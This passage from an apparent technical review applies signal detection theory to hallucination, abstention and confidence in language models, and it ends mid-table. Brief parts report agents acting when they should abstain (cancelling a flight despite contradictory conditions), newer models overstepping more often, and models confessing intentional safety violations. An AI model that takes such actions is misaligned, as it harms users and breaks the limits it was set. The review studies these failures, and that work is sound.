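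The contrast was greater in mid-2026. On the original version of the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, at 65%. MiniCPM5-1B's low rate does not show that it could tell what it knew. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and a model that knows little can come close to that by abstaining on most questions, while losing almost no right answers.

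On version 1.1, which launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), at 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

These figures imply that, of the two leaders, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 70%, and Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

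| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have got under half of the questions right.

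Whether Carbon discriminates better than Fable 5.1 depends on how many questions each would get right if forced to answer. If both would get 72% right, and partial answers count as abstentions, Carbon's d′ is about 1.9 and Fable 5.1's is about 0.8. If Carbon would get 80% right and Fable 5.1 69%, Carbon's d′ is about 1.4 and Fable 5.1's is about 1.6. The second case may be less likely, because Carbon would have had to hold back a great many right answers, but the leaderboard results don't rule it out. A forced run for each model would settle which discriminates better.

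### Rates near 0 or 1

When a model answers nearly every question, or nearly none, d′ depends on a handful of cases. The log-linear correction prevents infinite values by adding half a case to each count and one to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5)/(questions the model would get right + 1)

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it in a study of safety refusals, where some models refuse all or none of the requests in a group.

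The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no evidence, so the result depends partly on the size of the test. If o4-mini would have got every question it abstained on wrong, its corrected d′ is about 1.0 on a test of 1,000 questions and about 1.4 on a test of 4,326 with the same percentages. The difference arises only because the half case is a smaller fraction of the larger total.

As with model A, a better remedy is to give the model a stronger reason to abstain, such as a penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. Both rates then move away from 1, and the estimate depends on more questions. Researchers should also report the estimate's uncertainty. To measure it, *AgentAbstain* resamples its tasks 10,000 times and recalculates d′ each time. Its d′ estimates range from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 95% intervals for those two models do not overlap.

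A standard approximation gives similar intervals for GPT-5-mini. Its d′ of 1.25 would have a margin of about ±0.2 with 1,000 questions and about ±0.1 with 4,326. Most of this uncertainty comes from the hit rate, because the model would get only about a fifth of the questions right. These margins do not account for answers that change between runs.

### Stronger models miss harder questions

Each model's forced run determines which questions count as known, so a stronger model has to recognise its errors on a smaller and usually harder set. This could be easier if the remaining questions are so obscure that the model has no candidate answer, or more difficult if many sources repeat the same mistake, since the evidence for the wrong answer may then be as strong as for a right one. A difference in d′ between a weak and a strong model may therefore be partly due to the different questions.

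The choice of questions has a similar effect even for one model. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Of those 60, it answers all 30 easy ones and 18 of the 30 harder ones. It also answers 10 of the 40 questions it would get wrong.

| | All 100 questions | Without the 30 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 26% |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
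| d′ | 1.52 | 0.93 |
| c | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 19% | 19% |

The model behaves the same way in both columns, but it seems to discriminate worse and to be more cautious once the easy questions are removed. Unlike d′, the published hallucination rate does not change, because it excludes questions the model answered correctly.

Benchmark designers often remove easy questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, half the original number. The company removed saturated questions, which current models had largely mastered, and warns that most models score lower as a result. The change in questions would also affect any comparison of d′ between the two versions.

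SimpleQA has a subtler selection bias. Its writers kept questions that OpenAI models had answered wrongly, so those models and closely related ones may make unusually many confident errors on the test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in AA-Omniscience, because GPT-5 wrote and filtered its questions.

To compare two models more fairly, researchers can calculate hit rates only on questions that both models get right when forced to answer, and false-alarm rates only on questions that both get wrong. Both models are then scored on the same questions. This comparison leaves out questions that only one model gets right, so it should supplement the full estimates. Reporting results by difficulty would also show whether a difference between models is confined to the easy questions.

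### Grading errors

Most benchmarks use another language model to grade replies, and that model may make one kind of error more often than the other. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such graders with human labels on 900 answers. One set of instructions told the graders to reject anything that the reference answer did not support, and another told them to reject only contradictions and false details. Under the stricter instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of 300 answers from Mistral-7B that the human annotator had accepted, and accepted none that the human had rejected. Under the looser instructions, it wrongly rejected 40 and wrongly accepted 17.

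Much of the problem came from answers that added true details to a correct reply, so benchmarks that ask only for a name or number should suffer less from it. Still, a small rate of grading errors can distort the estimates. If a grader marked 10% of GPT-5-mini's right answers as wrong in both runs, the model's d′ would fall only from 1.25 to 1.21. If it marked 5% of the wrong answers as right, d′ would fall to about 1.05 and forced-answer accuracy would rise from 21.8% to 25.7%. Accepting wrong answers distorts the estimates more here because GPT-5-mini gives so many of them when forced to guess.

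The grader also has to recognise abstentions. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), an automatic detector found 43 abstentions among 100 replies, while most of the human annotators found 33. The detector misclassified 13 answers as abstentions and missed 3 abstentions. It misclassified most of those answers because it gave too much weight to hedging. For example, some replies discussed insufficient information at length but still ended with a definite answer. If a detector misclassified a fifth of GPT-5-mini's answers as abstentions, the model's estimated d′ would fall to about 1.0 and its estimated c would rise to about +0.3, making the model look more cautious than it is.

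Benchmarks grade hedged replies differently. In an example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a model replies that it is not aware who proposed a thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted. SimpleQA's grader marks the hedged reply about the Dutch footballers as incorrect. Both replies contain the right answer and a wrong alternative, but the first counts as an abstention because it begins by admitting ignorance.

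Partial answers need a rule too, since signal detection theory has only two kinds of case. The difference between a partially correct answer and an incorrect one can be small. AA-Omniscience's grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is NumPy version 1.5.0, but "25" as partially correct when the reference answer is 24.8. Researchers can count partial answers as wrong or leave them out, as long as they do the same in both runs.

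Changing the grader can change scores even if the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after it upgraded the graders for its wider index of model intelligence. Researchers could check a sample of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions by hand to estimate each kind of grading error and correct for it.

### What a benchmark must record

To estimate knowledge, discrimination and the threshold separately, researchers need to run the model twice on the same questions and record the result for each question in each run. For GPT-5-mini, percentages alone were enough only with an assumption about which answers stayed the same between runs. Question-level results let researchers check that assumption, compare models on shared questions and calculate intervals. The forced run, in which the model is told to guess, should include several attempts per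 question, and researchers should record any replies where the model still declined.

Some current proposals for better benchmarks omit this second run. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, recommends scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, reporting the abstention rate, breaking results down by capability and publishing calibration measures. These changes would make the first run more informative, but an abstention rate doesn't show how many abstentions were over-refusals. *KGHaluBench*, for example, treats abstention rates of 49.7% for GPT-5-Mini and 55.9% for GPT-oss-20B as signs of excessive caution, but a model that knew only two-fifths of the answers could abstain that often without over-refusing.

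Another design changes the questions instead of the instructions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. It counts any abstention as false when the correct answer is available. But abstaining is justified when the model doesn't know which option is correct. The paired questions test whether a model notices that the answer is missing. To measure over-refusal, the benchmark would also need to make the model choose an answer when the correct one is present.

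The record should also include the exact prompts, the full replies, the grader's version and its error rates against human labels. For models that rarely abstain, such as o4-mini, it should include at least one more run with a stronger reason to abstain, which also gives a second point on the ROC curve.

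## How well can models tell what they know from what they do not?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Calibration does not measure how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that withholds answers below a set confidence level would withhold all of them or none.

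Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports a calibration error for each model and suggests that a high value may indicate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, although it hallucinates every time, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right, although it never hallucinates.

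Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, an operator can read its "90%" as 70%. This correction leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't change the AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect discrimination.

### The cost in discarded answers

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUCs for realistic factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, a method that measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning, had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68–0.72 on biographies, which involve many obscure facts.

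To work out how much a model with such values would lose by abstaining, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution weighted toward high values and scores for wrong answers from one weighted toward low values. The two distributions overlapped heavily. They then rescaled the scores to make the calibration almost perfect. The AUC was 0.71.

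The simulated model abstains whenever its score is below a cut-off. To reduce wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the cut-off has to remove four-fifths of them, which means a false-alarm rate of 0.2. At that cut-off, the model withholds 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%. The share of right answers withheld falls below 5% only when the AUC is at least 0.95, and Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches this level on questions that depend heavily on stored knowledge.

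The equal-variance formulas give similar results. An AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.71), or about 0.78. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2,

z(H) = d′ + z(FA) = 0.78 − 0.84 = −0.06

so the hit rate is about 0.48, and the model loses 52% of its right answers. The table extends this calculation to other values of AUC. Its last column uses a stricter target, in which at most 5% of the answers the model gives are wrong.

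| AUC | d′ | Right answers lost if errors fall to 5% of all questions | Right answers lost if errors fall to 5% of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.78 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.79 | 1.14 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | 27% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 17% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 7% | 11% |

A 5% target for wrong answers is much harder to meet as a share of the answers given than as a share of all questions. In the simulation, the model gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. Someone who relies on those answers probably cares more about the 12% than about the 5% of all questions. At an AUC of 0.71, reducing the share of answers that are wrong to 5% would mean giving up nearly all the right answers.

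The equal-variance formulas predict the trade-off in real data well. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a small component trained to predict whether a model's answer is right. The model was right on 81% of questions, and the component's AUC was 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, 95% of the answers the component kept were right. Errors fell from 19% to about 3% of all questions, but the component also rejected 24% of the right answers.

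The share of right answers a model must withhold to limit its errors also depends on how much it knows. GPT-5-mini's AUC on SimpleQA is about 0.81, estimated from its two runs, but the model would get 78% of the questions wrong if it answered them all. To bring its errors down to 5% of all questions, it would have to withhold about 61% of its right answers. It would then give about 9 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions and abstain on the other 86.

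### Measurements on newer models

Many of the models in that review are now old. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested 33 newer models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The AUC ranged from 0.50, which is chance, for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77 and GPT-5.4 only 0.65.

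Some results on medical questions are higher. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) computed AUCs from the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. Six models scored from 0.78 to 0.90, with GPT-6 Luna Decisions near the top. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study with 108 questions, reported AUCs of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano, but 0.87 for the older GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5.5 got every question right, so its AUC could not be computed.

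Models can therefore reach AUCs of about 0.9, but these results come from multiple-choice tests. Judging an answer may be easier when the correct one is among the options than when the model has to recall an obscure name. Performance also varies with the kind of question. The trained component with an AUC of 0.88 reached only about 0.6 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. That estimate is based on only 164 answers, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

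How well models can tell what they know also varies by subject. In the MMLU study, the average AUC was 0.75 for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, but only 0.66 for natural science and for formal reasoning. The models got the fewest answers right in the applied subjects, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Cacioli suggests, without testing it, that a model either remembers a specific legal or medical fact or doesn't, whereas a chain of plausible steps in a formal problem can end in a wrong answer. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a single confidence cut-off for all subjects will work less well on scientific questions than on professional ones.

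### More knowledge or better awareness of its limits?

Yona and colleagues claim that models have improved mainly by storing more facts, rather than by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They base this partly on a plot of results on SimpleQA Verified. In the plot, most leading models answer almost every question, and the models that frequently abstain give fewer right answers. No model has both high accuracy over all questions and high accuracy on the questions it attempts.

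This is weak evidence about discrimination, because most of these models, like model A, rarely abstain. Some newer models also come closer to combining high accuracy on all questions with high accuracy on the questions they attempt. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and, if partial answers count as abstentions, more than 90% of those it attempted.

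Researchers have trained probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise true statements, but the probes often fail on new kinds of statement. In another experiment, models trained to confess their own misbehaviour learned to confess intentional safety violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model often has no internal sign that its answer is wrong, so no training could teach it to report the error.

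The opposing view is that models do represent whether their answers are true, and that better probes will find this representation. Yona and colleagues consider the search worthwhile but doubt that a single representation of truth covers all the rare facts a model might be asked about. Some critics worry that work on self-awareness would slow the growth of models' knowledge, and Yona and colleagues reply that models need both. They also respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers, pointing out that a model can flag one doubtful date without hedging everything else. They propose that models express uncertainty instead of only answering or abstaining.

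Cacioli's MMLU data allow a more direct test of the claim. A newer model can have a higher AUC because it assigns lower confidence to its errors, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older model's AUC. To distinguish these explanations, he took the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and checked how the newer model handled them.

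| Older and newer model | AUC | Confident errors the newer model corrected | Change in confidence on those it still got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.80 to 0.79 | 38% | +0.2 points |

The Gemma results support Yona and colleagues. Gemma 4 knew many more of the answers but was almost as confident as Gemma 3 when it was wrong. It also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, and its average confidence on those was 91.

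Opus 4.5 seems better at self-assessment than Opus 4.1, which counts against the claim. However, Opus 4.5 also stated lower confidence on questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly and it answered correctly, so part of the change may have been greater caution on difficult questions. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, accuracy rose but the AUC did not. The claim therefore describes some generations of models better than others. These comparisons also depend on few errors, since the best models got only about 5% of the questions wrong.

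A low AUC may also be due to the way researchers measured confidence. Cacioli had separately tested 20 of the 33 models by asking them to keep or withdraw each answer. The models' scores on that test had zero rank correlation with their AUCs for stated confidence on MMLU. The two tests also used different questions, so the difference in format may not fully explain the lack of correlation. Still, the result makes it risky to conclude from one kind of confidence score that a model is generally poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

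Errors in processing the replies can also make a model's self-assessment look poor. In the first version of the MMLU study, GPT-oss-120B's confidence appeared to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. The software had failed to find a confidence value in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. When Cacioli excluded those replies, the AUC rose to 0.80.

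### Does the M-ratio measure self-monitoring?

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first released in March 2026, Cacioli applied the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, along with Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in all. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score.

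The M-ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.05 and put the models in the opposite order to AUC. This suggested that the models whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones used the least of the information available to them.

That interpretation fails because the models made no separate yes-or-no judgement, so both d′ and meta-d′ came from the same log-probabilities. If the distributions for right and wrong answers had equal variance, the M-ratio would be close to 1. With unequal variance, it can differ from 1 just because d′ changes with the threshold. On the earlier curve with a slope of 0.8, for example, the ratio between the two values of d′ is 1.50/1.76, or 0.85, even though both values describe the same score and its ability to discriminate is fixed. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the slopes of the z-transformed ROC curves, so they mainly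 reflected the shapes of the distributions.

The current version of the paper, from July 2026, drops the M-ratio and also corrects the automatic scoring, which had often marked long answers wrong even when they contained the right name. The scorer had rejected 53% of one model's answers that human graders marked correct, and 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets, from 43% to 56%, and lowered its AUC from 0.86 to 0.79. An earlier finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence mostly disappeared.

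On the corrected data, TriviaQA AUCs range from 0.76 for Gemma-2 to 0.85 for the base version of Llama-3, close to the range in Yona and colleagues' review. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models, which agrees with the MMLU results even though the questions and the confidence measure were different. The scorer still makes errors, more often for some models than for others, so small differences between models may not be real.

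Cacioli also calculated how much each model's accuracy would rise if it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Accuracy would rise from 48% to 74% for the base Llama-3, from 58% to 83% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3, and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2. He reports that these gains followed the informativeness of the models' confidence exactly. But a model that is already more accurate has less room to improve. The largest possible gain was about 48 points for the base Llama-3, 42 for the instruction-tuned version and 37 for Gemma-2. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 achieved the largest share of its possible gain (59%), followed by the base version (55%) and Gemma-2 (47%). Gemma-2's confidence was still the least useful of the three, but the exact match between gain and informativeness is partly due to differences in accuracy.

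### When wrong answers are fluent

A score based on probabilities measures how natural an answer's wording is for the model as well as how likely the answer is to be true. An answer can have a low probability because the model would have phrased it differently. For example, a model that usually replies in full sentences may assign a low probability to a bare surname, even if the surname is correct.

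In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which is mainly about temperature, Cacioli fed answers to the two Llama-3 models and Mistral and recorded the probability each model assigned to them. In most conditions, the models assigned higher probabilities to their own wrong answers than to the correct answers as TriviaQA words them, and estimated discrimination was about zero. When he replaced the models' own errors with randomly chosen wrong answers, discrimination rose to a d_a of between 1.7 and 3.4, which corresponds to AUCs from about 0.89 to 0.99. He concludes that the models have a signal of truth, but that the fluency of their own errors hides it.

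The comparison probably exaggerates both results. A model tends to assign a high probability to a wrong answer it has just generated. A random wrong answer may not even fit the question, so a model could assign it a low probability without knowing the right answer. The study also used the scorer that missed many correct answers, so some of the answers it marked wrong were correct. The experiment shows that wording affects these scores, but not how large the hidden signal is.

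Methods such as semantic entropy reduce the problem by comparing the meanings of several answers instead of their wording. They still fail if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) looked for such persistent errors by asking each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and settings. They called an error a confabulation if the model never gave the right answer or expressed doubt, and a semantic illusion if at least one variation produced the right answer.

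They then used these categories to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detection methods gave higher scores to replies that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors, and they were especially poor at detecting confabulations. If a benchmark counts "I'm not sure, but maybe 1962" as an error, a method's published AUC can be high partly because the method detects the hedge. Its AUC among confident answers, where users most need the warning, may be much lower.

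For confabulations, the model's internal signals were more informative than its output, which lends some support to the view that better probes could improve discrimination. The line between confabulations and semantic illusions is less certain, because an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers the question correctly even once in many attempts. In these cases, models typically answered correctly on only 13–17% of the paraphrases, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

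### A limit on pretrained models

Some hallucinations follow from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this creates pressure to generate false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof connects generating statements to classifying them as valid or invalid.

Suppose someone gives a model a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors. They classify a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed cut-off, equal to one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that, approximately,

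rate of errors when generating ≥ 2 × rate of errors when classifying

The exact result subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. The first is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. The second is the size of the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total probability of those same statements in the training text.

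There are two ways to misclassify a statement, and both lead to false output. The model has a substantial probability of generating any false statement above the cut-off. It gives valid statements below the cut-off less probability than it should, but a model that matches the training text must still give the right total probability to everything below the cut-off. The few valid statements there each get little probability, so most of that total goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test mixture.

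Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation would be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. Country capitals appear many times, so the theory doesn't predict errors about them.

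Rarity in training does not explain every hallucination. Books and articles tend to be listed in several places, such as publishers' pages and authors' publication lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store such information poorly even when the training text repeats it.

The limit applies to pretrained models because pretraining pushes them to match the text, and it does not make hallucination unavoidable after further training. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements, and the limit doesn't apply to it because its replies no longer match the text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in this sense, though its stated confidence, which is a different kind of calibration, could still be accurate. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training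 text would not be enough to prevent hallucination, since a model that matches the text would abstain about as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time, but later training can reward abstention directly.

Yona and colleagues cite an earlier form of this result as part of a theoretical limit on eliminating hallucinations. But the result does not explain why AUCs are so often between 0.70 and 0.85. A model could guess the birthday of everyone missing from its training text and still have a perfect record of whose birthdays it had seen. Only about 1 in 365 guesses would be right, so that record would separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly.

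## What moves the threshold, and does discrimination stay fixed?

Signal detection theory predicts that payoffs, instructions and expectations move the threshold but leave discrimination unchanged. If language models behave this way, an operator can choose how cautious a model should be and use its ROC curve to find the resulting hit and false-alarm rates. If a cautious prompt also changes discrimination, d′ describes the model and prompt together, so values measured with different prompts are hard to compare.

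Researchers have tested the prediction by changing temperature, prompts, model versions and internal activations. Most of these changes moved the threshold more than discrimination, but few left discrimination exactly the same. The studies use different yes-or-no decisions and different signs for c. In the values below, a higher c means more caution, as before.

### Temperature changes the answers

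The longest test on factual questions, Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (March 2026), concerns temperature. To choose its next token, a model gives every candidate token a score, divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If only two one-token answers are possible and one scores one point higher, the model picks that answer over 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2.

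Temperature doesn't change the underlying scores, so Cacioli compared it to a payoff, which changes the response but not the evidence. He preregistered the prediction that AUC would stay constant between temperatures of 0.1 and 1 while c changed steadily.

He tested three models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, giving 168,000 answers in total. He sorted the answers' average log-probabilities into 20 equal-width bins, using the same bin edges at every temperature. These are some of the results on TriviaQA.

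| Model | Temperature | AUC | d_a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.43 | −2.85 |
| | 1 | 0.77 | 1.39 | −2.40 |
| | 2 | 0.81 | 1.50 | −2.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.03 | −2.51 |
| | 1 | 0.84 | 1.45 | −1.92 |
| | 2 | 0.86 | 1.57 | −1.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.86 | −2.88 |
| | 1 | 0.71 | 1.97 | −2.69 |
| | 2 | 0.76 | 2.15 | −2.56 |

The prediction failed. The threshold moved, but AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15 over the full range of temperatures in the six combinations of model and question set. Cacioli had planned to treat only differences of up to 0.016 as negligible. Accuracy fell in every combination, with the base Llama-3 answering 59% of TriviaQA questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 34% at 2.

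Changing the temperature differs from changing the payoffs because it can change the answer itself. A baggage screener who fears losing their job still looks at the same suitcase, but a model at a higher temperature may give a different answer, so its confidence is then about that new answer. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of log-probabilities, which separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly, and not to better knowledge. A plausible mechanism is that a model at a higher temperature sometimes picks an answer it rates as unlikely. Such answers are usually wrong, and their low probabilities make them easy to spot.

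Cacioli had likened high temperatures to liberal responding, yet c rose with temperature. This rise means that fewer answers scored above the fixed cut-offs. It does not mean that the models became more reluctant to answer, since the main experiment gave them no reason to abstain.

Some of the rise in AUC may come from how the scores were binned. A d_a of 1.86 should correspond to an AUC of about 0.91, but Mistral's measured AUC at the lowest temperature was 0.62. At low temperatures, most answers have high probabilities and fall into a few bins. That leaves few well-spaced points on the ROC curve, and joining them with straight lines underestimates the area. As the temperature rises, the scores spread over more bins and the estimate improves.

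Cacioli reports that AUC was robust to the choice of bins. But at a temperature of 1, with the same answers and scorer, an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported AUCs of 0.83 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and 0.86 for Mistral, well above the 0.77 and 0.71 in the table. In the current version, Cacioli finds that the informativeness of confidence stayed nearly flat across temperatures in three of four models while accuracy fell. This result is closer to the original prediction about discrimination, but changing the temperature still isn't a pure threshold shift, because the number of right answers also changed.

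### Unequal variance and the limits of the study

The slope of the z-transformed ROC curve was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, ranging from 0.52 to 0.87, compared with a typical value of 0.80 for human recognition memory. Cacioli's explanation is that models store some facts firmly and others barely, so the evidence for right answers varies widely, whereas wrong answers are best guesses, and the evidence for them clusters in the middle.

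The July reanalysis, which used bins with equal numbers of answers and a better scorer, gave slopes of 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and 1.18 for the base version. Some models therefore seem to have unequal variance, but its size and even its direction depend on the analysis.

The scorer was the study's largest weakness. In a check of 1,200 answers, it had missed 30% of those that humans marked correct. The later check found that the share of missed answers differed greatly between models, which makes comparisons between models unsafe, contrary to the March paper's argument that the misses lower every estimate alike. Comparisons of one model across temperatures are less likely to be distorted, as long as the model words its answers similarly at each temperature.

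A planned cross-check was also inconclusive. Cacioli gave the models 2,000 of the questions again with four answer options each, expecting a similar d′. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 got 97.5% right, too close to perfect to estimate d′ precisely, and d′ in this format exceeded d_a by 1.9 on average. The study covers only compressed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from two families. It also measures log-probabilities, which reflect fluency as well as truth.

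### Instruction tuning and a cautious prompt

One exploratory comparison in the same study examined instruction tuning, which turns a base model that continues text into one that follows requests. At a temperature of 1, the two versions of Llama-3 had nearly the same d_a (1.45 before tuning and 1.39 after), but c was 0.48 lower after tuning. Cacioli concludes that instruction tuning mainly changed the response policy.

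Discrimination remains roughly similar under the corrected scoring, at 1.47 and 1.35. The conclusion about policy is weaker because it rests on one pair of models, and the lower c shows only that the tuned version assigned higher probabilities to its answers.

Cacioli also tried system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a user's question, that encouraged either bold or cautious answers. The prompts did not shift the threshold in graded steps. Under the cautious prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama-3 declined 10.6% of questions and Mistral declined 8.0%. Among the confidence scores, the threshold c fell by 0.01 to 0.11, a small move away from caution, and discrimination, d_a, fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

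Cacioli suggests that the prompt disrupted the models' processing. But if his analysis left out the declined questions, d_a could have fallen even if the models' ability was unchanged. A model that declines where it is least confident removes many errors that would have been easy to detect from its confidence score, and the remaining answers are harder to sort into right and wrong. Deciding between these explanations would require forced answers to the declined questions.

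### Agents that should sometimes not act

For agents, *AgentAbstain* (July 2026) offers a cleaner test because its tasks come in 263 pairs. Each pair contains a task that an agent should carry out and a nearly identical one in which a single change makes acting wrong. For example, a request to rebook a flight may contain contradictory conditions, and some agents cancel the existing flight before they notice the contradiction. A second model judges whether the agent abstained. The benchmark sorts tasks by whether the agent should act, not by whether the model knows a fact, so its d′ is not comparable with d′ for factual questions.

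Across 17 models, the decomposition separates two kinds of change between model versions. The percentages below are calculated from the published d′ and c.

| Model | d′ | c | Acts when it should | Acts when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | −0.49 | 87% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | −0.76 | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | −0.13 | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | −0.47 | 91% | 34% |

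From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, the threshold fell by 0.27 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41) while d′ barely changed. The newer model completes more of the tasks it should, but it also goes ahead with more tasks on which it should abstain. *AgentAbstain* notes that training that rewards action would produce this pattern, although comparing two released models cannot show which part of their training caused it.

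GPT-5.5 also acts more often than GPT-5.4 when it should hold back, even though its d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78. Those failures alone are therefore a poor measure of its judgement. With GPT-5.4's value of c, GPT-5.5 would have acted wrongly on about 22% of the tasks that called for abstention, instead of 34%. The intervals for the two values of d′ overlap slightly, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain.

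*AgentAbstain* also changed the prompt while keeping each model fixed. A mild instruction allowed three models to decline or ask a question if something was unclear. A strong one listed checks before acting and required the model to stop if any failed. The researchers wrote the strong instruction with full knowledge of the benchmark's categories.

| Model | Added instruction | d′ | c | Acts when it should | Acts when it should not |
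|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | −0.01 | 81% | 20% |
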